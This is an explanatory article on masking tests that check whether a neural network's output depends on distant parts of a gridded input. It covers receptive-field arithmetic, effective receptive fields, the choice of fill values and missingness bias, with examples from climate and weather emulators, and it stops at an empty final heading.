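# Masking tests for whether a neural network uses distant parts of its input, and how to read the difference images

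## What the masking test is and the terms it uses

Many neural networks take in a grid of numbers and return another grid. For example, a weather network predicts tomorrow's temperature map from today's, and a segmentation network labels every pixel in a photograph. A masking test directly checks whether such a network's output at one location depends on its input at another. The tester runs the network on an ordinary input, overwrites a small region of that input, runs the network again and subtracts the first output from the second. Wherever the difference is not zero, the output depended on what the region held.

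In *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) ran this test on an emulator of North Atlantic sea temperature. An emulator is a network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a physical simulation. They found no change beyond a thin rim around the masked region. This contradicted the climate scientist they consulted, who expected teleconnections, which are links between the weather or sea temperature of places far apart.

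The patch is the small region of the input grid that the tester masks. The fill value is whatever replaces the data inside it, such as zero, a long-term mean or data from another case. Let F be the network, x the intact input and x′ the same input with the fill value in the patch. The difference image is D = F(x′) − F(x), computed cell by cell, so a negative number means that masking lowered the output at that cell. The sign convention varies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, defines the same quantity for a single output number with the opposite sign, as intact minus masked. The far field is the set of output cells farther from the patch than a distance that the tester has to state.

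### Grids, channels and convolutions

A gridded input usually holds several numbers at each cell, one per channel. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the example of a colour photograph, which has red, green and blue channels. In scientific grids, channels can also hold different variables or times. Metzl, Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Scales Matter*, forecast thunderstorms from four satellite bands and a lightning count, each at two times, which makes ten channels on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The emulator that Xu and colleagues tested takes 36 monthly temperature maps as 36 channels on a grid of 70 by 125. A patch therefore spans channels as well as cells, and blanking one month of it is a different experiment from blanking all 36.

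The main operation in these networks is the convolution, which slides a small table of weights, called the kernel, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the same weights by the cells underneath and adds up the products to get one output cell. Distance matters in a convolutional network because each convolution computes an output cell from only a few neighboring input cells. A fully connected layer has a weight from every input to every output, so the distance between cells doesn't matter there.

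The stride is the number of cells the kernel moves between positions. At stride two, the output has about half as many cells along each side, so one step on the new grid spans two cells of the old one. Padding is the values, usually zeros, that a convolution adds around the grid so that the kernel has something to multiply at the edge. Without padding, a three-by-three kernel turns a four-by-four grid into a two-by-two one. Adding a border one cell wide keeps the size the same. The border zeros enter the sums just as data would, so a patch near an edge needs care.

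### A moving average worked by hand

One of the simplest convolutions replaces each cell in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Applying it twice gives a two-layer network small enough to check on paper.

In a long row of zeros with a single 9, the first average spreads the 9 into three 3s. The second turns these into 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, centered on the original 9. The 1 on the left is the average of the 0, 0 and 3 under the kernel, and the 2 beside it is the average of 0, 3 and 3. If the patch is the cell with the 9 and the fill value is zero, the masked row and its output are all zeros.

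| Position relative to the patch | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, input intact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, patch masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference image | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

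Five outputs change and the rest stay exactly the same. The sum for a cell three places away has no term that involves the patch, so no fill value can change it.

Each output is a weighted sum of five inputs, with weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9. These five cells are the output's receptive field, meaning all the input cells that the architecture allows to affect it. Each numerator is the number of routes from that input through the middle layer to the output. An input two cells away has one route, and the input directly underneath has three. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that in real networks, too, input cells near the centre of the receptive field have more routes to the output and carry more weight.

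Adding layers reduces the outer cells' influence further relative to the centre. A third average widens the receptive field to seven cells with weights (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1)/27, and the outermost cell now has a seventh of the centre's weight, down from a third. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that the weights approach a bell curve as more such layers are added, so most of the receptive field contributes very little. The effective receptive field is the part of the receptive field whose influence in the trained network is above a stated threshold. With the threshold at half the centre's weight, the two-layer average has an effective receptive field of three cells. Luo and colleagues use a much lower threshold for some measurements, about 4.6% of the centre's value. Because the size of the effective receptive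 field depends on the threshold, a reported size means little unless the threshold is also given.

The influence curve plots the size of the output change against distance from the patch. In the same toy example, it is 3, 2, 1 and then zero. The dependence matrix is the table of how much each output cell changes when each input cell changes, with a row for every output cell and a column for every input cell. For the double average, each row holds the same five weights, shifted one cell from the row above, and zeros elsewhere. Masking a single cell reveals one column, so finding every column for just one channel on a 70 by 125 grid would take 8,750 masked runs.

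The zeros in the worked example are exact. In a large network, however, two runs on the same input can differ in the last digits because computers round their sums. The noise floor is the size of the differences that computer arithmetic alone produces. A change no larger than this is not evidence that the output depends on the masked part of the input.

The example is simpler than a trained network because averages are linear, so the difference image would be the same whatever the rest of the row held. Trained networks have nonlinear steps between their convolutions, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the toy network finishes by subtracting 2 from each output and replacing any negative result with zero. On the row with the lone 9, the output is then 1 at the patch and zero elsewhere, and masking changes only that cell, by −1. On a row filled with 9s, masking the same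 cell changes five outputs, by −1, −2, −3, −2 and −1, because they all stay above zero. The weights, patch and fill value are the same in both runs, so the difference image depends on the input as well as the network, and a blank image for one input doesn't show that the next will also be blank.

### Capacity, response and need

Saying that a network "uses" distant input can mean that its architecture allows that input to affect the output, that the trained network responds to it on the examples being tested, or that its accuracy depends on that input. Masking the distant input and subtracting the outputs shows whether the trained network responds. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) draws much the same distinctions for graph networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links instead of cells on a grid. In its experiments, models with similar architectural reach differed widely in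 how they used distant information.

Whether the architecture allows a patch to influence an output pixel can be calculated from the kernel sizes and strides, without any data. Metzl and colleagues calculate that each output pixel of their thunderstorm network can draw on a square of input at most 221 cells wide. A patch 150 cells away from an output pixel lies outside that square, so the difference image will be blank at that pixel however the network was trained. They also warn that 221 is a maximum and that the network may not use all the pixels in the square.

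How much of the permitted region a network does use depends on training. Luo and colleagues followed a segmentation network whose receptive field was 505 cells on a side. Its effective receptive field was about 100 cells across at the start of training and nearly 150 at the end, with the architecture unchanged throughout. (They measured it by gradient-based attribution, which scores input cells using derivatives of the output, and not by masking.)

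Measuring accuracy requires the right answer, which a difference image doesn't use. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) separates methods that track a model's output from those that track its loss, the error against the truth. Recent work on gridded data often tracks the error. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters divided a velocity field into four zones, set one zone at a time to zero and scored each by the rise in mean squared error. *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* (2026) describes masking a single grid cell at a time. For the Mumbai model, the largest increase in rainfall error from masking one cell was 2.86 millimetres a day.

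An error score can miss a response completely. Suppose a forecast is one degree too warm at some cell, and masking a distant patch lowers it by two degrees, making it one degree too cold. The squared error is unchanged, so the patch scores zero for importance, while the difference image shows −2.

A rise in error also doesn't prove that the task requires the distant data. It shows that this network, which was trained with those data, does worse without them. A network trained without them might have learned to compensate, and testing that requires retraining. In *Spatial Context or Memory?*, Kong (2026) trained forecasters that only ever received data from a window of nearby sensors. Kong calls the extra error from using a window instead of every sensor the "spatial gap". In one linear system that Kong solved exactly, with a window reaching one grid point to either side, using eight past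 snapshots instead of one closed about 65% of the gap.

Inferring response from accuracy is just as unreliable. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when a model solves a synthetic task almost perfectly, its range approximates the range of the task, but models on real data do not reach zero error and give no exact estimate. Bianchi adds that a low average error can hide failure on distant interactions, because they may contribute only a small part of the loss. The best reason to run a masking test on a network that already forecasts well is that it can still be ignoring the far side of the map.

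### From a grey square to a difference image

The method began with image classifiers, which return a label for a whole photograph. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They called the procedure occlusion, a name that much of the literature still uses. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits Zhou and colleagues with changing the fill value from plain grey to random pixel values in 2014.

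An occlusion heat map and a difference image look alike and are easy to confuse. In the heat map, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out, the colour at a region stands for the result when that region is hidden. The map lies on the input grid, and each position of the grey square requires another run of the network. It shows one row of the dependence matrix, or how one output changes as different patches are masked. A difference image lies on the output grid and shows one column, or how every output changes when one patch is masked. Zeiler and Fergus got one class score to plot from each position of the square, whereas masking a single patch on the grid that Xu and colleagues used gives 8,750 changes at once.

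## How far the network can see, and how far it ought to

A difference image that shows no change far from the masked patch means little if the network's architecture could not carry the patch's influence that far. The same result is expected if nothing in the real system could have travelled that far during the forecast. A tester can work out both distances before masking anything. The network's reach follows from its layers, and the physical reach follows from the speed of whatever carries the influence and the length of the forecast step.

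### Counting the receptive field

For a plain stack of convolutions, the receptive field is r cells wide, where

r = 1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sᵢ₋₁)

Here kᵢ is the kernel size of layer i, and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. The product is 1 for the first layer, which has no layers before it. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (Lan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form and applies it to a network that predicts how crystal grains grow in a metal. The formula works because a kernel k cells wide covers k − 1 cells beyond the first, and if earlier layers have strides greater than 1, neighbouring cells on its grid are more than one input cell apart.

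In a network with a 5×5 convolution with stride 2 followed by three 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, each output cell can draw on a square of 17 by 17 input cells, eight to either side of the center. The width starts at 1 cell, and the 5×5 layer adds 4. Each 3×3 layer adds 2 cells on a grid where one step spans two input cells, so it also adds 4, for a total of 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17. If the 5×5 layer came last, the total would be only 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11, because its stride would not widen the reach of the 3×3 layers.

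Some networks use dilated kernels, which leave gaps between the cells they read. A kernel of size K with dilation d spans d(K − 1) + 1 cells (Köhler, 2026, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*). This span replaces k in the formula, so a kernel of size 3 with dilation 4 counts as nine cells wide.

Some authors report the full width of a receptive field, and others report its reach in one direction. Köhler reports the reach, so ten layers of three-wide kernels have a reach of 10, which is a width of 21. The terms vary too. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025), an earlier paper by the same Köhler, lists an "effective receptive field" of 11 cells for a convolutional network with ten hidden layers. That number comes from the architecture alone, so it describes a plain receptive field in the sense used here. It is also a reach, and the full width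 is 23 cells.

The formula suits networks whose grid only gets coarser. Many networks that return a full-size grid, such as the U-Net, shrink the grid and then enlarge it again. For these it is easier to pick one output cell and count backwards, writing down at each layer which cells of the previous grid feed it. Suppose a small one-dimensional network has a three-wide convolution, a layer that averages cells in pairs, another three-wide convolution on the coarse grid, a layer that copies each coarse cell into two fine ones, and a last three-wide convolution. Numbering the cells from 0, the count for two neighbouring outputs goes like this:

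| Going back through | Cells that feed output 10 | Cells that feed output 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | 9 to 11 | 10 to 12 |
| Copying (upsampling) | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Coarse convolution | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| Averaging in pairs | 6 to 13 | 8 to 15 |
| First convolution | 5 to 14 | 7 to 16 |

The receptive fields of outputs 10 and 11 are both ten cells wide, but output 10 reaches five cells to the left and four to the right, while output 11 reaches four to the left and five to the right. A one-cell patch at position 5 can therefore affect output 10 but not output 11. Outputs 9 and 10 share one receptive field and outputs 11 and 12 share the next, so as the patch moves, the edge of the changed area moves in steps of two cells. As a result, the changed area in a difference image from such a network is often slightly lopsided, and this doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

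U-Nets also have skip connections, which pass fine-grid values directly to the late layers. The tester traces each route through the network separately and includes every cell that any route reaches. Most of the reach comes from the coarse levels. Köhler points out that after four halvings of the grid, one three-wide convolution reaches 16 of the original cells in each direction. Without the halvings, that would take 16 layers.

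Software can also find the receptive field. Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at one output cell and 0 at all the others, then run back-propagation, the routine that computes derivatives during training, back to the input. Any input cell whose gradient is not exactly zero lies inside the receptive field. A cell with a zero gradient may still lie inside it, because the common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero also blocks the gradient wherever it does so. If that step zeroes the chosen output cell, the whole gradient vanishes. The remedy is to repeat the calculation with several random inputs and random weights and keep every cell whose gradient is ever non-zero. Very deep networks also need double precision. In a stack of 48 layers that each average 3×3 cells, the weight of the corner cell is 1/9⁴⁸, which single precision rounds to zero.

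### Components that reach the whole grid

One layer that combines values from the entire grid is enough to make the receptive field global, whatever the kernel sizes of the others.

Attention can connect distant parts of the input directly, because each position's new value is a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on their contents. Vision transformers cut the grid into tiles and apply attention between all the tiles, so each layer still covers the whole input. Köhler notes that some variants restrict attention to local windows and shift the windows from layer to layer, so their reach grows with depth and the tester has to calculate it.

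A Fourier layer rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, multiplies each wave by a learned number and converts back. Every wave stretches across the whole grid, so changing one cell changes the result everywhere. Such layers usually keep only the lowest frequencies. Koehler and Thuerey's Fourier network keeps 12 on a ring of 100 cells. If a layer passed those 12 frequencies (counting the constant one) through unchanged, changing one cell would alter the output on the opposite side of the ring by 1/23, or about 4%, of the change at the cell itself. The architecture doesn't remove these distant effects, though later layers can learn to cancel them.

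Designers often add global layers to capture long-range dependencies. Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, argue that the fixed local reach of convolutions can impede this. They propose a Fourier layer whose computation grows in proportion to the number of observations, whereas the computation for full attention grows with the square of that number.

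Global pooling is easier to overlook. It averages each channel over the grid, and some networks then use the averages to rescale every cell. Normalisation layers can also make every cell depend on the whole grid, because many subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation taken over it. Suppose a patch covers 100 cells of a 70 by 125 grid and masking lowers each by 5 degrees. The grid mean falls by 500/8,750, or about 0.06 degrees. A layer that subtracts the mean then raises every cell outside the patch by that amount, which is small but far above the noise floor.

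Group normalisation with a single group averages over all channels and cells of one example, so it belongs on this list. Koehler and Thuerey use it in their U-Net and their dilated network, but the reaches they give, 29 and 20 cells respectively, appear to count only the convolutions. A faint, nearly uniform change beyond 29 cells is therefore quite possible in that U-Net.

Batch normalisation works differently in training and evaluation mode. In training mode, it takes each channel's mean and variance over all cells of all examples in the current batch, so masking a patch shifts values across the whole grid and even in the other examples. In evaluation mode, it uses averages stored during training, so it multiplies and shifts each cell by fixed numbers and does not extend the network's reach. The grain-growth network of Lan and colleagues has batch normalisation after its main convolutions,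 so its calculated width of 35 cells holds only in evaluation mode. A tester who forgets to switch to evaluation mode may not notice if the intact and masked inputs go through in the same batch, because they then share one mean and variance and the distant shift cancels in the subtraction.

Less commonly, a layer looks up values at a computed position. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather network, PARADIS, in which one kind of layer estimates where the information arriving at each cell came from and fetches the value from there. The displacement depends on the data, so kernel sizes don't limit it.

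### Why the outer cells count for so little

In the double average worked by hand earlier, each outermost cell had a third of the weight of the centre cell. The imbalance becomes extreme with more layers, and Luo and colleagues derived how it grows.

Their simplest case is a stack of n convolutions with stride one, a single channel, no nonlinear steps and equal weights within each kernel. It is enough to follow one dimension. Scale the weights of a k-wide kernel to 1/k so that they add up to 1, and trace a route from an output cell back to the input. At each layer the route shifts sideways by one of k offsets, all with equal weight. The weight of an input cell is therefore the probability that a random walk of n such steps ends there. For a three-wide kernel the steps are −1, 0 and +1, and the variance of one step is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. For a kernel of any width it is (k² − 1)/12. The variances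 of independent steps add, so after n layers the standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

and by the central limit theorem the weights approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For the double average the formula gives a variance of 4/3, which is exactly the variance of the weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9.

Twenty 3×3 layers reach 20 cells in each direction, but σ is only √(20 × 8/12) = 3.7 cells. The effective receptive field extends about nine cells each way if the threshold is 4.6% of the centre's weight, and about eleven if it is 1%. Adding depth is an inefficient remedy. Eighty layers reach 80 cells, four times as far, but σ only doubles to 7.3, so the effective part shrinks by half relative to the receptive field.

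In one dimension, only one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) routes to the output starts at the cell 20 places away. Single-precision numbers carry roughly seven digits, so rounding would erase the effect of an ordinary change in that cell on the output. No masking test in single precision would detect this influence, even though the architecture allows it.

The derivation depends on assumptions that don't hold in real networks. Luo and colleagues assume that every layer has the same weights and, when the weights within a kernel are unequal, that they are positive. For random weights that average zero, they show that the variance of the gradient follows the same bell curve. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of that variance, so its curve is about 1.4 times as wide. To include the nonlinear steps, they have to assume that the gradients are independent of the weights.

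The central limit theorem describes the bulk of the curve but gives little information about any single point in its tail, which is the more serious limit for a test of distant dependence. In the example above, the Gaussian overstates the true weight twenty cells out by a factor of about a hundred. It is therefore a poor guide to how small the remaining influence is, although it still shows where most of the influence lies.

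In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the size of the effective receptive field grew as network depth to the power 0.56, close to the 0.5 predicted by their main result. Strides and dilation widened it considerably. Their analysis also shows that skip connections make it smaller.

### What trained networks settle on

All of this describes a network before training, and training can change the weights considerably. Luo and colleagues saw the effective receptive field of an image classifier grow during training, as it did in the segmentation network described earlier. The classifier's receptive field was 74 cells wide, more than twice the width of the 32-cell images, but the effective part did not fill the image at the start of training.

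Training enlarges the effective receptive field only up to a point, though. In their grain-growth network, which has a receptive field of 35 by 35 cells, Lan and colleagues counted the input cells whose gradient exceeded 1% of the largest. On average, these covered the area of a circle 12.3 cells across, or 9.7% of the full receptive field. They then trained networks of different depths to predict 10, 100 or 1,000 solver steps ahead. For each forecast length, the effective receptive field grew with depth and then levelled off, at a larger size for longer forecasts. The prediction error fell steeply until about that point and slowly afterwards. This is good evidence that the task set the limit, since the deeper networks could have used a larger area.

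Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FluxNet*, report a similar pattern for a network that simulates an alloy separating into two phases:

| Solver steps per prediction | Width of receptive field (cells) | Width of effective receptive field (cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 37 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 19.0 |

This table alone is weaker evidence, because the architecture's reach increased along with the forecast length and each row comes from a single training run. But the effective width only doubled while the permitted width quadrupled.

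These are all convolutional networks with a limited reach. The evidence is mixed on whether a network with global reach also learns to ignore what it doesn't need. Gao, Luo and colleagues (*Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, 2025) chose a wave equation for which they could calculate exactly how much each output point depends on each point of the initial state. The true pattern is an arc, because waves that arrive at the same moment started from the same distance away. They compared this pattern with the gradients of five trained networks. A transformer reproduced the arc well, although its attention could use any part of the grid. A Fourier network also reproduced it, but added bright specks across the rest of the domain. Two networks that work mainly with wave-like or learned basis functions instead of grid cells failed to recover the arc.

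The Fourier network still had a slightly lower prediction error than the transformer, 2.77% against 3.00%, so low error didn't guarantee a difference image without specks far from the patch. The ripples that a truncated Fourier layer produces are one plausible source of the specks. A tester who finds faint, scattered changes far from the patch in such a network should consider that explanation before reporting a teleconnection.

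### How far influence can travel in the real system

The domain of dependence of a point is the part of the earlier state that can affect what happens there by a given later time. If nothing moves faster than speed c, this domain extends no farther from the point than c times the elapsed time.

Numerical modellers have long had to account for this distance. The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition requires a solver, in each time step, to draw on cells at least as far away as a signal travels in that step. The CFL number is the number of cells a signal crosses per step, calculated as the speed times the time step divided by the cell width. A simple solver that updates each cell from its immediate neighbours needs a CFL number of at most 1. At a CFL number of 3, the new value should come from three cells away, but the solver only uses adjacent cells.

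The comparison with neural networks is close because some of these solvers are convolutions. Koehler and Thuerey write the simplest scheme for a substance drifting at constant speed as a kernel with two non-zero weights. If g is the CFL number, the weight is g on the upstream neighbour and 1 − g on the cell itself. The scheme becomes unstable above g = 1. A trained network can take longer steps, but it still needs information from the more distant cells that affect the result. *Acceleration of horizontal numerical advection for atmospheric modeling through surrogate modeling* (2026) states that with a CFL number of four, four cells in each direction influence a cell during one step.

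Pereira and colleagues take the fastest relevant signal in weather to be a type of gravity wave, a ripple in the atmosphere's layers, that travels at about 50 metres per second. Their network forecasts six hours at a time, and in six hours the wave covers 1,080 km. That is about ten cells on a one-degree grid, where cells are about 111 km wide, or 39 cells on a quarter-degree grid. Degrees of longitude shrink towards the poles, so at 60° latitude the same distance spans about 19 one-degree cells from east to west.

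Waves travel relative to the air, so wind shifts the circle of possible origins upstream by the distance the air moves. A steady wind of 30 metres per second shifts the circle by 648 km, putting its farthest upwind point 1,728 km away, or nearly 16 one-degree cells. A far field that starts at ten cells in every direction would then include places that the patch could legitimately affect.

PARADIS offers a partial check because its look-up layers can fetch values from anywhere. Pereira and colleagues plotted the positions these layers fetched from for one arbitrary location and date. The points roughly filled the 1,080 km circle, with some outliers beyond it. The researchers suspect that the outliers help to stabilise the network or reflect faster processes, such as the daily cycle of heating. One location is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had found the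 domain of dependence.

The 1,080 km figure depends on a judgement about which signals matter and is not a physical limit. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and would cover more than 7,000 km in the same six hours, but it has little effect on the weather. With much longer time steps, the calculation no longer gives a useful limit. In a 30-day month, a signal at 50 metres per second could travel 130,000 km, over three times around the Earth. The physics therefore doesn't rule out a teleconnection in a network that works from monthly maps, like the North Atlantic emulator. Whether that emulator's receptive field is large enough to capture one is a separate question.

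Some equations set no limit on how far away relevant input can be. In Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges, a change anywhere affects the solution everywhere at once. Solvers can also introduce long-range dependence. An implicit solver finds the new values of all cells together by solving one system of equations, so each new value depends on the whole grid, even if the physical signal moved only a few cells. If an emulator learns from such data, its response to cells farther away than the signal travelled may be justified.

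### Matching the receptive field to the distance

If the receptive field is shorter than the distance the physics requires, the network usually fails, and does so abruptly. Pereira and colleagues showed this by training small U-Nets to move a smooth blob across a quarter-degree global grid. They trained a separate network for each distance, which made the task as easy as possible. The deepest U-Net managed a shift of 42 degrees, but the two shallower ones did not because their receptive fields were too small. At 68 degrees the deepest one struggled too. A single look-up layer got worse only gradually as the distance grew, although it had just 20 parameters and each U-Net had roughly 45,000.

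Köhler's thesis compares architectures more broadly, using experiments from a benchmark first published in 2024. One experiment varies the CFL number, and so how far a substance drifts along a line in each step. Plain convolutional networks failed once the drift per step exceeded their receptive field. U-Nets and dilated networks handled longer drifts, and the distance barely affected a Fourier network. Across the benchmark's 46 set-ups, no architecture was best in all of them. But where the equation had a clear domain of dependence, local convolutional networks consistently did best, provided that their receptive field covered it.

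Köhler adds that networks need to reach somewhat farther than the strict distance. This may be because the outermost cells start with almost no weight. Ten 3×3 layers reach exactly the ten cells of the weather example, but the bell curve's σ is only 2.6 cells before training, so training would have to raise the weight of the outermost cells enormously. A few more layers, or one coarser level, make the same distance much easier to use. The experiments are limited to regular grids that wrap around at the edges, and they leave out transformers.

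The rule that a network must reach the source of a signal has an exception. If every state is a sine wave of one known wavelength, two neighbouring cells determine the entire wave. Koehler and Thuerey show that a kernel with two weights can then reproduce a solver's step exactly, even when the wave moves several cells. Real fields are less regular, but they are often smooth, so nearby cells carry some information about distant ones. A forecast can therefore be fairly good even when the network cannot reach the signal's source.

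The tester can use the two distances together to choose where the far field starts. On a quarter-degree weather grid with six-hour steps and little wind, a patch 20 cells away lies well inside the domain of dependence, so a blank response there needs explaining. At 60 cells, the physics predicts a blank response. If the network does respond at that distance, a layer that averages over the grid is one of the first things to check.

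## Choosing the patch and what to put in it

A convolution needs a number in every cell, so a tester can't delete part of a grid and must replace it with a fill value. Let d be the fill value minus the data inside the patch, and zero everywhere else. For a network F and input x, the difference image is D = F(x + d) − F(x), which depends on the fill value as much as on the data. A blank difference image shows only that this particular change had no effect.

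In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), researchers trained a fully connected network to predict global mean temperature from annual temperature maps. They then scored the input cells against several baselines, which are reference inputs that play much the same role as a fill value. Both the size and the spatial pattern of the scores changed substantially with the baseline. The researchers see this as useful because different baselines answer different scientific questions. They think one uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier, but that networks predicting quantities, as weather and climate networks do, need more care.

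### Fill values and the questions they answer

| Fill value | Question it answers | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Depends on how the data were scaled | Can be an impossible value, or almost no change |
| Long-term mean | What if this region had been normal? | Unnaturally flat, and almost no change if the region was already normal |
| Local mean or blur | Does the detail inside the patch matter? | Leaves the broad pattern in place |
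| Noise | Does the orderly pattern here matter? | Roughness that smooth fields never have |
| Inpainting | Does the patch hold anything its surroundings don't imply? | Can restore what the tester removed |
| Same region from another case | What if this region had been in another real state? | A seam where the two cases meet |
| Small smooth bump added to the data | How does the output respond to a slight push here? | No information about large changes |

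Blurring removes too little information for most tests of distant dependence. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out that a network can be insensitive to blur or added noise in a region and still rely heavily on that region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what was in them. A teleconnection usually starts from a broad warm or cold anomaly, which a blur or a local mean leaves mostly intact.

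One kind of noise fill draws random values from the image's own histogram. *IBO* (2024), a study of masking in microscope images of tissue, finds that this preserves local statistics better than a mean fill but can still introduce artefacts. On a smooth temperature map, the scrambled values would stand out. Their random variation also tends to average out in layers that combine many cells. The average of a 16 by 16 block of independent values has a sixteenth of the standard deviation of a single value. In the coarse layers, which give a U-Net most of its reach, a noise fill therefore acts much like a mean fill.

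Inpainting uses a second model to generate plausible content from the surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if a tester masks a dog's snout, the second model may draw the snout again. Smooth fields make this worse, because the surroundings often determine the patch almost exactly. Then d is close to zero, and the difference image is blank even if the network depends strongly on the patch.

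Copying the region from another case, such as the same month of another year, fills the patch with values that occurred there. In data with a warming trend, the other year should be close in time, or the trend becomes part of d. Comparing two such fills with each other, instead of with the intact input, also helps because both inputs then have a seam around the patch, so some of the seam's effect cancels.

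### When zero is the mean

The meaning of a zero fill depends on how the data were scaled. If the data are in kelvins, zero is absolute zero, which appears in no network's training data. If they were scaled with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole grid, zero is the grid's average temperature, perhaps 15°C, which would be an extreme heatwave in a polar winter. Ocean data sets may also use zero for land, in which case a zero fill resembles a new island.

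Climate researchers often use standardised anomalies. They subtract each cell's long-term mean for the time of year and divide by its standard deviation, so zero means normal for that place and season. Filling the patch with zeros therefore sets each cell to its long-term mean, which is sensible but can mislead.

Suppose a network adds half of the patch's average anomaly to its output at a distant cell, which is a strong dependence. In a month when the patch averages 0.1 standard deviations above normal, filling it with zeros changes the distant output by only −0.05. When the patch averages 2 standard deviations above normal, the change is −1. If the colour scale leaves changes below 0.1 white, the first difference image will be blank. This isn't evidence that the network ignores the patch, because the zero fill barely changed the patch's average.

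The remedy is to choose cases in which the region is far from normal and to report the size of d with the difference image. Borrowing the region from another case also helps. If the two cases are independent, d is typically √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations, compared with 1 for a mean fill. Even when the original region is exactly normal, the borrowed values typically differ from it by 1 standard deviation.

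### Inputs unlike the training data

A mask can also change the output because nothing like it appeared in the network's training data. Jain and colleagues called this distortion missingness bias. In 2022 experiments, they removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. For ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, they painted the squares black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the corresponding tiles before the attention layers, which requires no fill value.

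When half the squares were removed at random, the ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated labels, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. Its labels also changed quickly when the least important squares were removed first, so the loss of important content wasn't the main cause. Filling the squares with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. The transformer mostly kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

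This comparison changed both the network and the masking method. Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with the squares painted black. It showed more bias than when the tiles were dropped, but still much less than the ResNet-50, so part of its advantage came from the architecture.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found a clear sign that the pattern of black squares was itself misleading the ResNet-50. Accuracy, averaged over all masked fractions, was 18% when squares were removed at random and 34% when the most important ones were removed first, although random removal should do less damage. They attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze, whereas the important squares tend to be next to each other. A single compact patch should mislead the network less in this way.

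Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the bias by comparing how often the network predicted each class on masked and intact inputs. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its class scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are different for each fraction of the input masked. They fitted W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matched the network's answer on the intact one.

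Their image tests used a vision transformer with black patches. On chest X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Shift in class frequencies |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 |
| Average pixel value instead of black | 0.097 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.027 |
| Transformer modified to ignore masked tiles | 0.150 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

Retraining did better than MCal on brain scans. The small gain from ignoring masked tiles is more surprising, because Jain and colleagues found this kind of remedy very effective on photographs. How well it works evidently depends on the data set.

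A gentler-looking fill also isn't always safer. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether classifiers' predicted probabilities matched their accuracy on masked images. Using blur instead of zeros reduced the largest mismatch from 0.262 to 0.037 for a vision transformer, but made almost no difference for a ResNet-50 (0.418 against 0.416).

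### Masking inside the layers

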